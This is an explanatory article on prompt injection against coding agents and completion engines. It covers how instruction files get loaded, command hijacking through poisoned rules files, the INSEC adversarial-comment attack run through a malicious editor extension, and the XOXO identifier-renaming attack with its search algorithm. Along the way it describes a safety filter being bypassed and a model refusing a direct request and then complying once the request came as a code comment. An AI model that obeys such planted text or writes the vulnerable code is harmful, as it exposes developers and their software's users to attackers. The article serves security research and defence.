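# Prompt injection and manipulated instruction files in code-generation models: how attacks corrupt the code that is written

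## How code models take in instructions, and what counts as corrupted code

A code model is a language model that writes or edits program code. Early products completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, are coding agents, which let the model read and edit files, run commands and install packages. What the model writes depends on the text it receives, so anyone who can add to that text can try to change the result. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The resulting program can do what the developer asked and also contain a weakness the attacker wanted.

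### What the model receives

The developer's request is only a small part of the text that reaches the model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, treat a coding agent as a function A that turns an input X into code Y:

Y = A(X), where X = (s, q, r, C)

- **s** is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the agent.
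- **q** is the user prompt, the task that the developer types.
- **r** is the instruction file, a text file of project guidance such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules. Many authors call it a rules file.
- **C** is everything else: source files, documentation, bug reports, web pages, the output of commands. It can be empty, since a request for a standalone script needs no repository.

Together the four make up the context.

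OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains in detail how the company's Codex agent puts a request together. Codex sends a list of messages, each with one of four roles, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user or assistant. It places several inputs before the typed request: a description of the sandbox, any developer instructions from the user's configuration, a block of "user instructions" gathered from several sources, and a note on the working directory and shell. InfoQ's (2026) summary of the article lists AGENTS.md among these inputs. Both the block of user instructions and the typed request have the role "user". A server then arranges everything into one prompt and converts it into tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text.

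The context keeps growing after that. If the developer asks for a fix to a login page, the model might first ask to open a file. Codex opens it, appends the contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times in one turn. Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so the file's contents stay in the context until Codex compresses the conversation to save space.

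By this point the vendor's rules, the developer's request and a stranger's bug report are all part of a single sequence. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the root of the problem is the lack of a structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

The role labels only partly supply such a boundary. Developers can train a model to rank system text above user text and user text above tool output. In their survey, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) conclude that this training reduces attacks without eliminating them. The learned ranking is a tendency that well-framed text can overcome. The labels also identify only the channel through which text arrived, not who wrote it. If a stranger edited AGENTS.md last week, the stranger's sentence arrives under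 the same label as the rest of the file.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who is not the user plants instructions in material that the model will read later. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was a user prompting the model directly, for instance to get round its content restrictions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application which retrieves web pages or emails also retrieves any instructions in them, so an attacker can reach other people's sessions without accessing their machines. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines, and listed code imported from public repositories as one place to hide instructions.

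*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a more recent definition, which divides the input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data. In its example, an employer asks a model to assess a CV that contains a line telling the model to rate the candidate best. The division suits this case well because the model can ignore every instruction in the CV and still assess it as the employer wants.

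Most of C fits the same pattern, except for the instruction file r. A developer installs r so that the agent will follow it, but the file may have come from a stranger. A model that did not follow r would be safe from this route of attack, but the file would then serve no purpose. A defence therefore has to distinguish bad instructions from good ones within a file that is meant to contain instructions.

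### How agents find and load instruction files

Each agent has its own search procedure, and the details determine where a planted file would take effect.

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex looks for instruction files in the user's home configuration, then in each directory from the project root down to the current directory. It takes at most one file per directory, and uses AGENTS.override.md instead of AGENTS.md if both are present. It joins the files with blank lines and stops adding them at a combined 32 KiB by default. Files nearer the current directory override earlier guidance because they come later in the prompt.

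According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads every CLAUDE.md from the working directory and the directories above it, and concatenates them from the root down. By default it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md. A CLAUDE.md can import other files, and those can import more, to a depth of four. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's file imports something from outside the working directory. The text reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes it as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that if two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

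Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory once the agent reads or edits another file there, not at launch. This matters a good deal for security because opening an ordinary source file halfway through a task can bring new instructions into the context, so r isn't fixed when the developer presses Enter.

Cursor's *Rules* describes these files as "system-level instructions", and Cursor puts them at the start of the model context. Its project rules are stored in a folder under version control. An earlier version of its documentation listed the older .cursorrules file as supported but deprecated. The editor Zed accepts nine file names for compatibility with other agents. It checks for them in the order listed in Zed's *Using Rules* and uses the first match, so someone who adds a file with a higher-ranking name can displace a project's real instructions without editing them.

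### Who can write to the context

Attackers seldom need access to the developer's computer. The weakest attacker Maloyan and Namiot describe can only post issues, pull requests, code comments and web pages. A stronger one can also publish tools and extensions. Neither can change the agent's system prompt. The table sorts possible writers by the part of X their text would enter.

| Who | What they can write | Part of X |
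|---|---|---|
| Contributor to the project | Comments, variable names, file names, pull requests, instruction files | C and r |
| Bug reporter | The text of an issue | C |
| Package author | The package's source code, README and documentation | C, and r if the agent loads an instruction file from the package |
| Website owner | Pages that the agent fetches or finds by search | C |
| Publisher of shared rules | A ready-made instruction file | r |
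| Maker of an editor extension or connected tool | Tool descriptions and results; with enough access, the request on its way to the model | C, and possibly q and r |

Even a file name can carry instructions to a code model. Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in the editor Windsurf, which appended file names to the assistant's prompt, so instructions in a name could lead to data theft.

The people in the table face very different obstacles. A contributor's change usually has to get past a maintainer, but anybody can file a bug report on most public projects. Shared instruction files fall between these two. Wang and colleagues observe that these files are long and tedious to write, so developers download them from code-hosting sites and online marketplaces. One popular collection of Cursor rules had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub in 2025. These sites and marketplaces may do little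 review. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 agent skills, which are packages of instructions similar to rules files. A developer who reads such a file before using it may still miss invisible characters, which the model still receives.

### Code that works and is unsafe

Corrupted code does the requested job and also contains a weakness or behaviour that the attacker wanted. A database query is the standard small example. Suppose a developer asks for a function that looks up a customer's orders. In Python the core of a safe answer is:

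```python
db.execute("SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

An unsafe answer differs by a few characters:

```python
db.execute("SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

In the safe version, the question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the query and the name separately, and treats the name as a value whatever it contains. The unsafe version joins the name into the query before the database receives it. A visitor who types a name containing a quotation mark can end the value early, and the database will interpret the rest of the name as part of the command. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Depending on the program's database permissions, a visitor could read or alter other customers' orders.

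Both versions return Alice's orders when given the name "Alice". A test suite made up of similar names would pass either one, and a developer trying out the feature would see no difference. A name like O'Brien would break the unsafe version, so a test that included one would catch the problem. A static analyser, which looks for weaknesses without running the code, will often flag the joined string too, but other weaknesses are harder to detect.

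The example also explains the name "prompt injection". An agent that assembles a prompt joins outside text to instructions and sends the result to the model as one string, just as the unsafe function does with the database. Databases have offered placeholders as a remedy for decades, but language models have no equivalent that works reliably.

### How studies measure success

Studies of these attacks rely on a handful of measures, and similar-looking percentages can stand for quite different things.

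The **vulnerability rate** is the share of generated programs that contain a given weakness. It is often measured with a static analyser, so it counts any safe code that the analyser wrongly flags and leaves out any vulnerable code that it misses.

**Functional correctness** is whether the code does the job, which researchers usually check by running tests. They report it as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it they generate n programs for a task, count the c that pass, and compute

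pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k programs contains only failures. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Pass@1 is the measure that applies to a developer who accepts the first suggestion.

The **attack success rate** is the share of test tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal, and every study sets its own goal. Wang and colleagues count a success when the generated code imports the attacker's package instead of the legitimate one. Other studies count programs with a particular CWE weakness, or commands the agent ran.

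A single rate can hide details. For example, suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 database tasks, first without an attack and then with one.

| Invented results, 100 tasks | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is vulnerable | 15 | 50 |
| Works and is safe | 65 | 25 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 5 | 20 |
| Broken and safe | 15 | 5 |

The attack raised the share of vulnerable programs by 50 percentage points, from 20% without an attack to 70% with one (right-hand column). But 20 of the 70 vulnerable programs written under attack don't work, and a developer would probably notice and throw them away. The share of programs that both work and are vulnerable rose from 15% to 50%. The increase that the attacker can use is therefore 35 points, half the 70% that a careless report would give as the attack's success rate.

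The subtraction matters because models write insecure code even when no one is attacking them. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which about 40% of the code from assistants such as GitHub Copilot was insecure. The subtraction matters much less when the attacker's goal is something a model would almost never do by chance, such as importing a package the attacker has just invented.

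A study also has to directly count the programs that both work and are vulnerable. If it reported only that 75% of programs worked under attack and 70% were vulnerable, the share that was both could be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

### Poisoned training data and hijacked commands

An attacker can also corrupt generated code by corrupting the model. In training-data poisoning, the attacker publishes bad examples where model developers are likely to collect code, and a model later trained on them learns to imitate them. Maloyan and Namiot list training-data poisoning and output manipulation as the whole attack surface for the first generation of coding assistants, roughly 2020 to 2022, which only completed code from the surrounding text. Chat assistants and then agents took in far more text at the time of use, which gave attackers another route, indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues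 compared it with earlier backdoor attacks on language models and noted that it takes less skill and money and almost no control over the model. A poisoned model carries its flaw into every project that uses it, whereas an injection works only while the planted text is in the context. Deleting that text removes the cause but not the code already written.

Injection can also make an agent run commands on the developer's machine, for example to search for passwords and send them elsewhere. These attacks often use the same route as attacks that corrupt code, even the same rules file, but the damage happens during the session. Corrupted code can cause harm later, because it can pass review, ship in a product and harm people who never used a coding agent.

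The main measurement of command hijacking comes from AIShellJack, a test framework that Liu and colleagues built for their 2025 study. They wrote 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, and placed them in five real rules files from the popular Cursor collection. Each test opened a matching codebase in either Cursor 1.2.2 or Visual Studio Code 1.102 with GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to refactor it according to the rules, and logged the commands that ran.

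With Cursor choosing the model automatically, success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five codebases. On the TypeScript codebase the researchers also compared models:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Automatic choice | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% in the paper's breakdown of outcomes) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
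| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Attacks on the same model succeeded noticeably less often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the program around the model matters as well as the model. The framing of the payload mattered even more. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, 15 to 19 still succeeded after the developer's request changed, but at most one succeeded without the heading that presented the planted task as mandatory.

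The researchers let both editors run commands without asking for approval, which they describe as common practice, and ran each test once. Their matching rule was lenient and could count an attack as a success when a fifth of the expected command's tokens appeared in what the agent ran. But a manual check of 339 results confirmed the automatic verdict on 99.1% of successful attacks and found that 89.6% of them had carried out the intended action in full. The published rates don't subtract how often agents would take the same actions without an attack. This matters little for a payload that creates a user account, but some payloads in the "discovery" category, where Cursor's automatic mode averaged 91.1%, resemble things an agent might do anyway, such as listing environment variables. The models date from mid-2025, and their vendors have since replaced them.

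One of the study's experiments did produce corrupted code. To test whether blocking the terminal would stop the attacks, the researchers changed the payload so that the agent would write the malicious commands into a Python source file and run it. Of 314 attempts on one Python codebase, 297 produced the file and 277 (88.2%) produced one with malicious content. A developer who later ran the program would execute the commands without any approval prompt from the editor. However, the planted code was a plain system call that a reviewer could spot, and attempts were counted whether or not the refactoring itself worked. The 88.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of attempts that met the stricter standard of the invented example, which was working code with a hidden fault.

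## A comment added to every completion request: the INSEC attack

In plain code completion, the service receives the code before the cursor (the prefix) and the code after it (the suffix), and returns text to go between them, without the developer typing a request. *Practical Attacks against Black-box Code Completion Engines* (Jenko, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack named INSEC, which adds one short comment to the prefix, could make such services write insecure code far more often. A revised version, *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML and added three models to the study.

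### An extension that edits the request

In the main scenario, the attacker has persuaded a developer to install a malicious extension for their code editor. Whenever the editor asks for a completion, the extension inserts a line into the prefix before the request leaves the machine. The service might then receive something like this:

```python
def orders_for(db, name):
    # (the attacker's comment, about five tokens long)
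    rows = db.execute(
```

The second line exists only in the request, not in the developer's file, so the developer sees an ordinary function and an ordinary suggestion for finishing it.

Jenko and colleagues built a working Visual Studio Code extension that finds GitHub Copilot's installation folder and adds a short JavaScript function to Copilot's code. After the editor restarts, that function inserts the comment into every request. In their demonstration, Copilot normally completed a database query with a placeholder, which is the safe form. With the function in place, it suggested building the query by string formatting, which allows SQL injection.

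The researchers did not test the extension on real users. They cite reports that malicious extensions have reached millions of downloads and argue that the marketplaces' basic scans are easy to evade. An attacker could also intercept requests on their way to the service or offer developers a malicious wrapper around a commercial model.

INSEC is a black-box attack. The attacker can send text to the completion service and read what comes back, but doesn't know the model's parameters, its training data or even how it divides text into tokens. They do all their testing through their own access to the service before building the comment into the extension. The task is harder than an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user can keep rewording one prompt until it works, because the same comment has to work in files the attacker has never seen. It also has to avoid spoiling the many completions that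 have nothing to do with security.

### Searching for the comment

The attacker first picks a type of weakness and collects short programs whose next line could be either safe or unsafe. The search then has five steps:

1. The attacker writes a varied set of starting comments.
2. They insert each comment into the training programs, request 16 completions per program, and measure how many are vulnerable. The 20 comments with the highest rates form the pool.
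3. They change each comment in the pool at random. A program picks how many tokens to replace, picks their positions, and fills each position with a random token.
4. They measure the vulnerability rates again and keep the best 20. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. They test the surviving comments on held-out programs, which played no part in the search, and choose the one with the highest rate.

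The researchers used four training programs per weakness, so each rate was measured on only 64 completions. With a sample that small, a comment with a true rate of 50% could easily score 44% or 56% by chance. The best score in a pool of 20 therefore probably overstates that comment's true rate, so the final choice needs fresh programs.

The program changes the comment at random. For a five-token comment, it is equally likely to replace any number of tokens from one to five, so a fifth of the changes discard the whole comment. The comments improve only because the program keeps the ones that score best. The score is also its only feedback, whereas a later attack on rules files uses an agent's full record of its work.

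Keeping a pool of comments lets the search develop ones that perform poorly at first. In one C program, the task was to reserve memory for a piece of text with an exclamation mark added, and the unsafe version reserved too little. None of the starting comments produced this mistake in more than 14% of StarCoder-3B's completions. The search eventually reached 63% with a descendant of a random string that a search keeping only the best comment would have discarded from the initial pool. But with the same number of queries, a very large pool leaves too few for each comment. Of the sizes tested between 1 and 160, a pool of 20 gave the strongest attack.

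To make the search practical, the researchers wrote simple rules to recognise each weakness, because running a full static analyser on every completion would have been too slow. They used the analyser only for the final results. They also simplified the search by using a publicly available tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, from a different code model. In tests on StarCoder-3B, it worked nearly as well as the model's own, while a tokeniser made for general text produced much weaker attacks.

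### What the starting comments contain

Jenko and colleagues used five kinds of starting comment. The simplest is a reminder that the code has a vulnerability that still needs fixing. The safe and unsafe versions of a line often differ by only a few tokens, so another kind is an instruction to use the unsafe tokens or to avoid the safe ones. For a third kind, the researchers gave the service an unsafe program and had it fill in the comment above the unsafe line. They also tried strings of random tokens.

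The remaining kind claims that the program has already sanitised its input. If a customer submits a script instead of a review to a website that displays reviews, other visitors' browsers may run it, a weakness called cross-site scripting. The usual protection is a function that converts the characters browsers treat as code into harmless equivalents. A programmer should apply it only once, because applying it twice can make "fish & chips" appear on the page as "fish &amp;amp; chips". Code that follows a sanitising step therefore normally uses the value as it is.

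INSEC's comment contains the text of a step that sanitises the review. The computer ignores comments when it runs the program, so the review remains unsanitised. But the model predicts the next line from all the text before it, including comments. Because the review appears to have been sanitised already, the model is likely to write a next line that doesn't sanitise it.

Of the five kinds, comments about specific tokens led to the winning attack for most weaknesses, and the reminder about an unfixed vulnerability did so least often. Some comments worked without any search. One that named an insecurely short encryption key length led CodeLlama-7B to use that length in 100% of its completions. In a program that served files from a web server, a comment naming an unsafe function made 65% of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's completions vulnerable. The search raised this to 96% by keeping the function's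 name and replacing the words around it with non-ASCII tokens.

Most of the finished comments are hard for a person to interpret. They mix words and fragments of code with emoji and letters from several alphabets. A developer who found one in a source file would probably be suspicious, but the extension keeps it out of the file.

### The experiment

The tests covered 16 CWEs: seven in Python, five in C or C++, two in JavaScript, and one each in Ruby and Go. They included SQL injection, weak encryption and several kinds of memory error. The researchers assembled 12 tasks for each CWE from an earlier study of Copilot, from code on GitHub and, where those ran short, from GPT-4. They used four tasks for the search, four to choose the final comment and adjust settings, and four for the reported results.

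The researchers collected 100 completions for each test task and checked them with CodeQL, a widely used static analyser. They knew which weakness to expect, so they ran only the relevant checks. In a manual review of 50 samples, 98% of the vulnerabilities that CodeQL reported were real.

To test whether the comment made ordinary completions less accurate, the researchers took about 600 tasks based on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, and removed one line from each solution for the service to fill in. The right-hand column below shows pass@1 under attack as a percentage of pass@1 without the attack.

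| Completion engine | Vulnerable completions under attack | Functional correctness retained |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | 74% | 78% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 76% | 89% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 62% | 84% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 67% | 88% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 73% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct (version 0914) | 73% | 101% |
| GitHub Copilot (June 2024) | 67% | 96% |

Without the attack, 22% of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's completions were vulnerable, and the comment added 51 percentage points. Jenko and colleagues report an overall increase of more than 50 points, and the largest increase was about 60. The 101% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct means its score on ordinary tasks was slightly higher with the comment than without it, most likely by chance.

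The two columns come from different tasks. The study didn't run functional tests on the security tasks, so it doesn't give the share of completions that both worked and were vulnerable. Some of the 73% may have been broken. This is probably a small problem, because the researchers chose weaknesses that a change of a few tokens can introduce, and such changes often leave the program working. The HumanEval results indicate whether developers would notice that their completion tool had become worse, which also matters to the attacker. StarCoder-3B's users might have noticed, but Copilot's probably wouldn't have.

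Another test used 333 tasks from real GitHub repositories and compared each suggested line with the one in the repository. Across six models, the comment reduced similarity scores by 8.1% on average and by 16.2% at most.

INSEC's effect varied widely between weaknesses. On CodeLlama-7B, more than a third of the CWEs had vulnerability rates above 90% under attack, and some of them had started near zero. The rate for cross-site scripting didn't rise, because the model already wrote that weakness so often. The effect on functional correctness also varied, with some comments reducing it by 25% or more and others hardly changing it. With only four test tasks per CWE, the result for any single weakness is much less certain than the average.

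Each rate in the table is also an average over 16 attacks, each with its own comment. A developer with one comment installed would see more of only one weakness. The researchers tried stacking several comments on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, one per line. Four together kept both the vulnerability rate and functional correctness high. All 16 together still almost doubled the normal vulnerability rate, but lowered functional correctness more.

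The search was cheap. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the most expensive CWE used 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens, which cost about $5.80 at the time. For the models the researchers ran themselves, the search took around six hours, with an estimated cost of $6 to $12 for rented computing.

### Position, length and transfer between models

Jenko and colleagues tested most of their design choices on StarCoder-3B. They compared seven places for the inserted text, from the beginning of the prefix to the end of the suffix. The line directly above the completion gave the best combination of vulnerability and functional correctness. They attribute this to the models' ability to follow instructions in a comment on the previous line. Inserting the same text without a comment symbol lowered the vulnerability rate by 6 points and functional correctness by 11, since the stray text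 could change the program's meaning.

A one-token comment was too short to have much effect. Five tokens worked well, and longer comments were no better. At 80 tokens, the attack became less effective and functional correctness fell. The final attacks therefore used five tokens, except for six of the weaknesses on Copilot, which needed 10 or 15.

Comments developed on one model also worked on others. Those optimised for StarCoder-3B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate from 22% to 55%, and those optimised for CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59%. Optimising directly on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct raised it to 73%. An attacker could therefore get roughly two-thirds or more of that last increase without querying the target during the search, which would help against a service that limits queries or watches for repeated ones.

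The researchers attribute these results to three properties of the models: they follow instructions, they have learned both secure and insecure ways of writing code, and the more capable ones can ignore a short comment that is irrelevant to the task. If so, the attack could work better on more capable models. The StarCoder2 results fit this explanation, since both the vulnerability rate and functional correctness rose with model size. But three models from one family are weak evidence of how future models will behave.

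### What an attacker with an extension gains

A malicious extension can run commands with the developer's permissions. Its author could steal passwords or edit the source code directly, so it isn't obvious why they would manipulate completions instead.

One reason to corrupt code rather than steal a password is that corrupted code remains after the extension is gone, whereas a stolen password is useful only until the developer changes it. According to the lay summary of *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, an attacker could exploit the code once the product is public.

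Corrupted completions are also harder to trace than direct edits to source files by the extension, which the developer might notice. With INSEC, the developer reads the suggestion, accepts it and saves it to the project under their own name. Anyone who later finds the weakness has little reason to suspect an attack, because GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct made the same kinds of mistake in 22% of completions without any attack.

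The extension could instead rewrite completions after they arrive. Jenko and colleagues set this option aside as difficult and costly, because the attacker would need a tool that could add a working flaw to almost any piece of code. INSEC uses the victim's own completion service to add the flaw. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because an extension could send the code to a small model on the attacker's server, although a company might notice the traffic.

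INSEC also gives the attacker little control. The attacker can't choose which file receives the weakness, and the developer may reject the suggestion or a reviewer may catch it. If the weakness survives, the attacker still has to find it in the released product. The altered Copilot files remain on the developer's disk as evidence. The attack adds almost nothing for a thief who wants passwords, but it makes more sense for someone targeting the customers of the developer's employer.

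### Tests on newer models

All the models in the INSEC study date from 2024 or earlier, so its results are best read as describing models of that period. No one appears to have published a replication of the full procedure on a current commercial model.

In *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, the nearest imitation of INSEC, Zhao and Geng (2025) replaced the random search with comments written by a language model. They report an increase of more than 68 percentage points across 12 CWEs. However, they again tested GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and they used another language model to judge whether the code was secure. Their study suggests that readable comments can work as well as INSEC's strange ones, but it adds no evidence about newer models.

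In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Some, such as IBM's Granite 4.0, are newer than those in the INSEC study. They wrote 700 small, unfinished web applications in Python, each with a plain-English comment describing an insecure task. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions were vulnerable, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary programming tasks. They also reviewed every completion to confirm that it attempted the requested job, which the INSEC study did not do for its security tasks.

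These rates are higher than INSEC's, but they measure something different. Jenko and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the comment. Munir and colleagues compared web applications that pass a visitor's input to a sensitive operation with general programming exercises, many of which would have offered little opportunity for the same mistakes. They acknowledge that the gap reflects the type of task as well as the comment.

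Their prompt also told the model to complete whatever the comment marked. In one example, the comment asked for code that runs a system command named by the visitor, which is dangerous almost any way it is written. The comment was therefore the task itself, not a third party's addition to the developer's task. This may explain why its position in the file made no difference, whereas INSEC's comment worked best directly above the completion. The high rates show that these models will usually write insecure code when a comment asks for it, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when the developer has asked for something else.

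The study also provides little evidence that better models are more vulnerable to the attack. The vulnerability rate had no clear relationship with model size, and it averaged 84.5% for models trained to follow instructions, against 86.5% for those without that training. However, all ten models are small by current standards.

For the largest models, the evidence is sparse and conflicting. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that state-of-the-art models have become resilient to adversarial comments in code. But that paper studies models that look for vulnerabilities, and a model that ignores a misleading comment when reviewing code may still follow one when writing it. In a single contrary example from July 2026, Munir and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that would let users set their own administrator privileges,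 then wrote it when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program.

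## A renamed variable in shared code: the XOXO attack

INSEC depends on a strange comment that somebody might notice. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *XOXO*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to add any text. In their attack, a contributor renames something in a shared project, such as a variable, without changing how the program behaves. A coding assistant later reads the renamed code while helping another developer and writes insecure code. XOXO stands for cross-origin context poisoning, which refers to the mix of code from different sources in the assistant's context.

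### Automatic context gathering

When a developer asks for a new function, the assistant picks out code that looks relevant and adds it to the prompt. To find out what assistants send, Štorek and colleagues used a proxy to record the network traffic between the editor and the model. All seven assistants in their survey sent code from the file the developer was editing. All but Continue also sent code from other files in the project, and GitHub Copilot and Sourcegraph's Cody drew on other projects as well.

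Some assistants also carry over material from earlier chats, or let the developer name a whole folder to include. These controls can add files to the context but can't remove the ones the assistant chose automatically. The developer may therefore never learn that a colleague's or stranger's file was part of the prompt.

### One word removed from a Django project

The researchers demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot with a project in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django normally builds database queries itself and keeps the visitor's input separate from the command, but programmers can also write raw SQL. The attacker changed the name `USE_RAW_QUERIES` in the project to `RAW_QUERIES`. Renaming a variable everywhere it appears doesn't change what the code does, so the website worked as before. But when the other developer used Copilot to write a search function, the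 function was vulnerable to SQL injection.

The control is the same project with the original name, so the renaming is the only difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Copilot runs its model at a low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most probable one. The intercepted traffic showed a temperature of 0.0 for Copilot's completions and 0.1 for its chat. One successful demonstration establishes only that the attack is possible, not how often a renaming like this would work.

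The search function got past the AI-based filter that Copilot had used against insecure suggestions since February 2023. Štorek and colleagues reported the problem to GitHub before publication, and later experiments led them to believe that GitHub has blocked this specific attack. They don't think a patch can fix the underlying problem, which is that models respond differently to pieces of code that mean the same thing.

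Three further examples, from tests on the models themselves, show what this looks like. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to write a function that redirects visitors only to addresses within a given domain. Simplified, the check it wrote changed from the first line to the second:

```python
host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)   # original names
host.endswith(domain)                           # after one renaming
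```

If the domain is example.com, the second version also accepts attackerswebsiteexample.com, which anyone could register. The renamed item was a parameter of a function that saves text to a temporary file and has nothing to do with web addresses. In the second example, GPT-4.1 left out a check for line breaks in text that goes into a web response's header. In the third, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote code that no longer converts the special characters in a username before displaying it. All three programs work but lack all or part of a precaution, so a reviewer would have to notice what is missing.

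### Greedy Cayley Graph Search

Most renamings have no such effect, so the attacker must search for one that does. The researchers' method, Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS), starts from elementary edits, each of which replaces one identifier, such as the name of a variable, function or parameter, with another. The attacker can compose two edits by applying one after the other, and every edit has an inverse that restores the old name.

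A Cayley graph shows everything such edits can produce. Each point is one combination of edits, and each line between points is one elementary edit. The graph is far too large to explore completely. A file with 10 identifiers and 1,000 candidate names allows 10,000 single edits and about 45 million pairs of edits.

To decide where to look, GCGS uses the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose the model receives context c and writes an answer y of |y| tokens. The confidence score is

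α(c) = (1/|y|) × Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₍<ₜ₎)

where the sum runs over the tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token in view of the context and the tokens before it. This is the length-normalised log-likelihood. The division by |y| matters because every additional token lowers the sum. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a sum of −4.2, while four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a sum of −2.8. The sums make the longer answer look less certain. The averages, −0.11 and −0.69, put the two in the right order.

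Štorek and colleagues found that if two edits each lower the model's confidence, applying both tends to lower it further:

α(both edits) ≤ the smaller of α(first edit) and α(second edit)

They tested this on randomly chosen pairs of edits, using open-weight models and two sets of programming tasks. The p-values were consistently below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Values this small rule out chance as the source of the average trend, but individual pairs can still break the rule.

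The search has two phases:

1. **Shallow exploration.** The program samples a set of elementary edits and tries each one alone. It records the model's confidence after each edit, and stops if the model's answer fails in the way the attacker wants.
2. **Deep greedy composition.** If no single edit is enough, the program goes back to the original code and adds the edits one at a time, beginning with the one that lowered confidence most. It skips any edit that conflicts with an earlier one, and checks the model's answer after each addition.

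If the second phase also fails, the program samples more edits and repeats both phases until it runs out of queries.

GCGS is a black-box attack, but it needs the probabilities of the output tokens as well as the text. GPT-4.1's interface supplied these probabilities but Claude's didn't, so the researchers attacked Claude with only the first phase, which they call unguided search. Low confidence is also only a rough guide for an attacker who wants insecure code, because a model can have low confidence in each of two safe answers or complete confidence in an unsafe one.

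### Results on eight models

The experiments didn't use a real assistant. For each programming task, the researchers put three other solved tasks from the same collection into the prompt, as stand-ins for code gathered from a project. They renamed identifiers in those three and left the task itself unchanged. All the main tests ran at temperature 0.

The attacks had two goals. For bug injection, the researchers used HumanEval+ (164 small Python problems) and MBPP+ (378), and counted a success when the model went from writing a correct program to writing one that failed at least one test. For vulnerability injection, they used CWEval, whose tasks have separate tests for function and security. An attack succeeded there if the generated code passed every functional test but failed at least one security test, which is the standard for corrupted code. Both success rates cover only tasks the model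 had solved correctly before the attack.

| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval | Average queries per CWEval attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024), unguided | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Codestral 22B | 78.7% | 99.4% | 62.6% | 2,927 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% | 2,984 |
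| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.0% | 3,239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% | 3,719 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 3,813 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 27.7% | 5,839 |

Štorek and colleagues summarise these results with four figures that are easy to confuse:

- **83.67%** is the average success rate for bugs, across both collections.
- **52.26%** is the average for vulnerabilities.
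- **73.20%** matches the average over all three collections. Two of them measure bugs, so bugs count for twice as much as vulnerabilities.
- **66.67%** is the highest vulnerability rate on any model.

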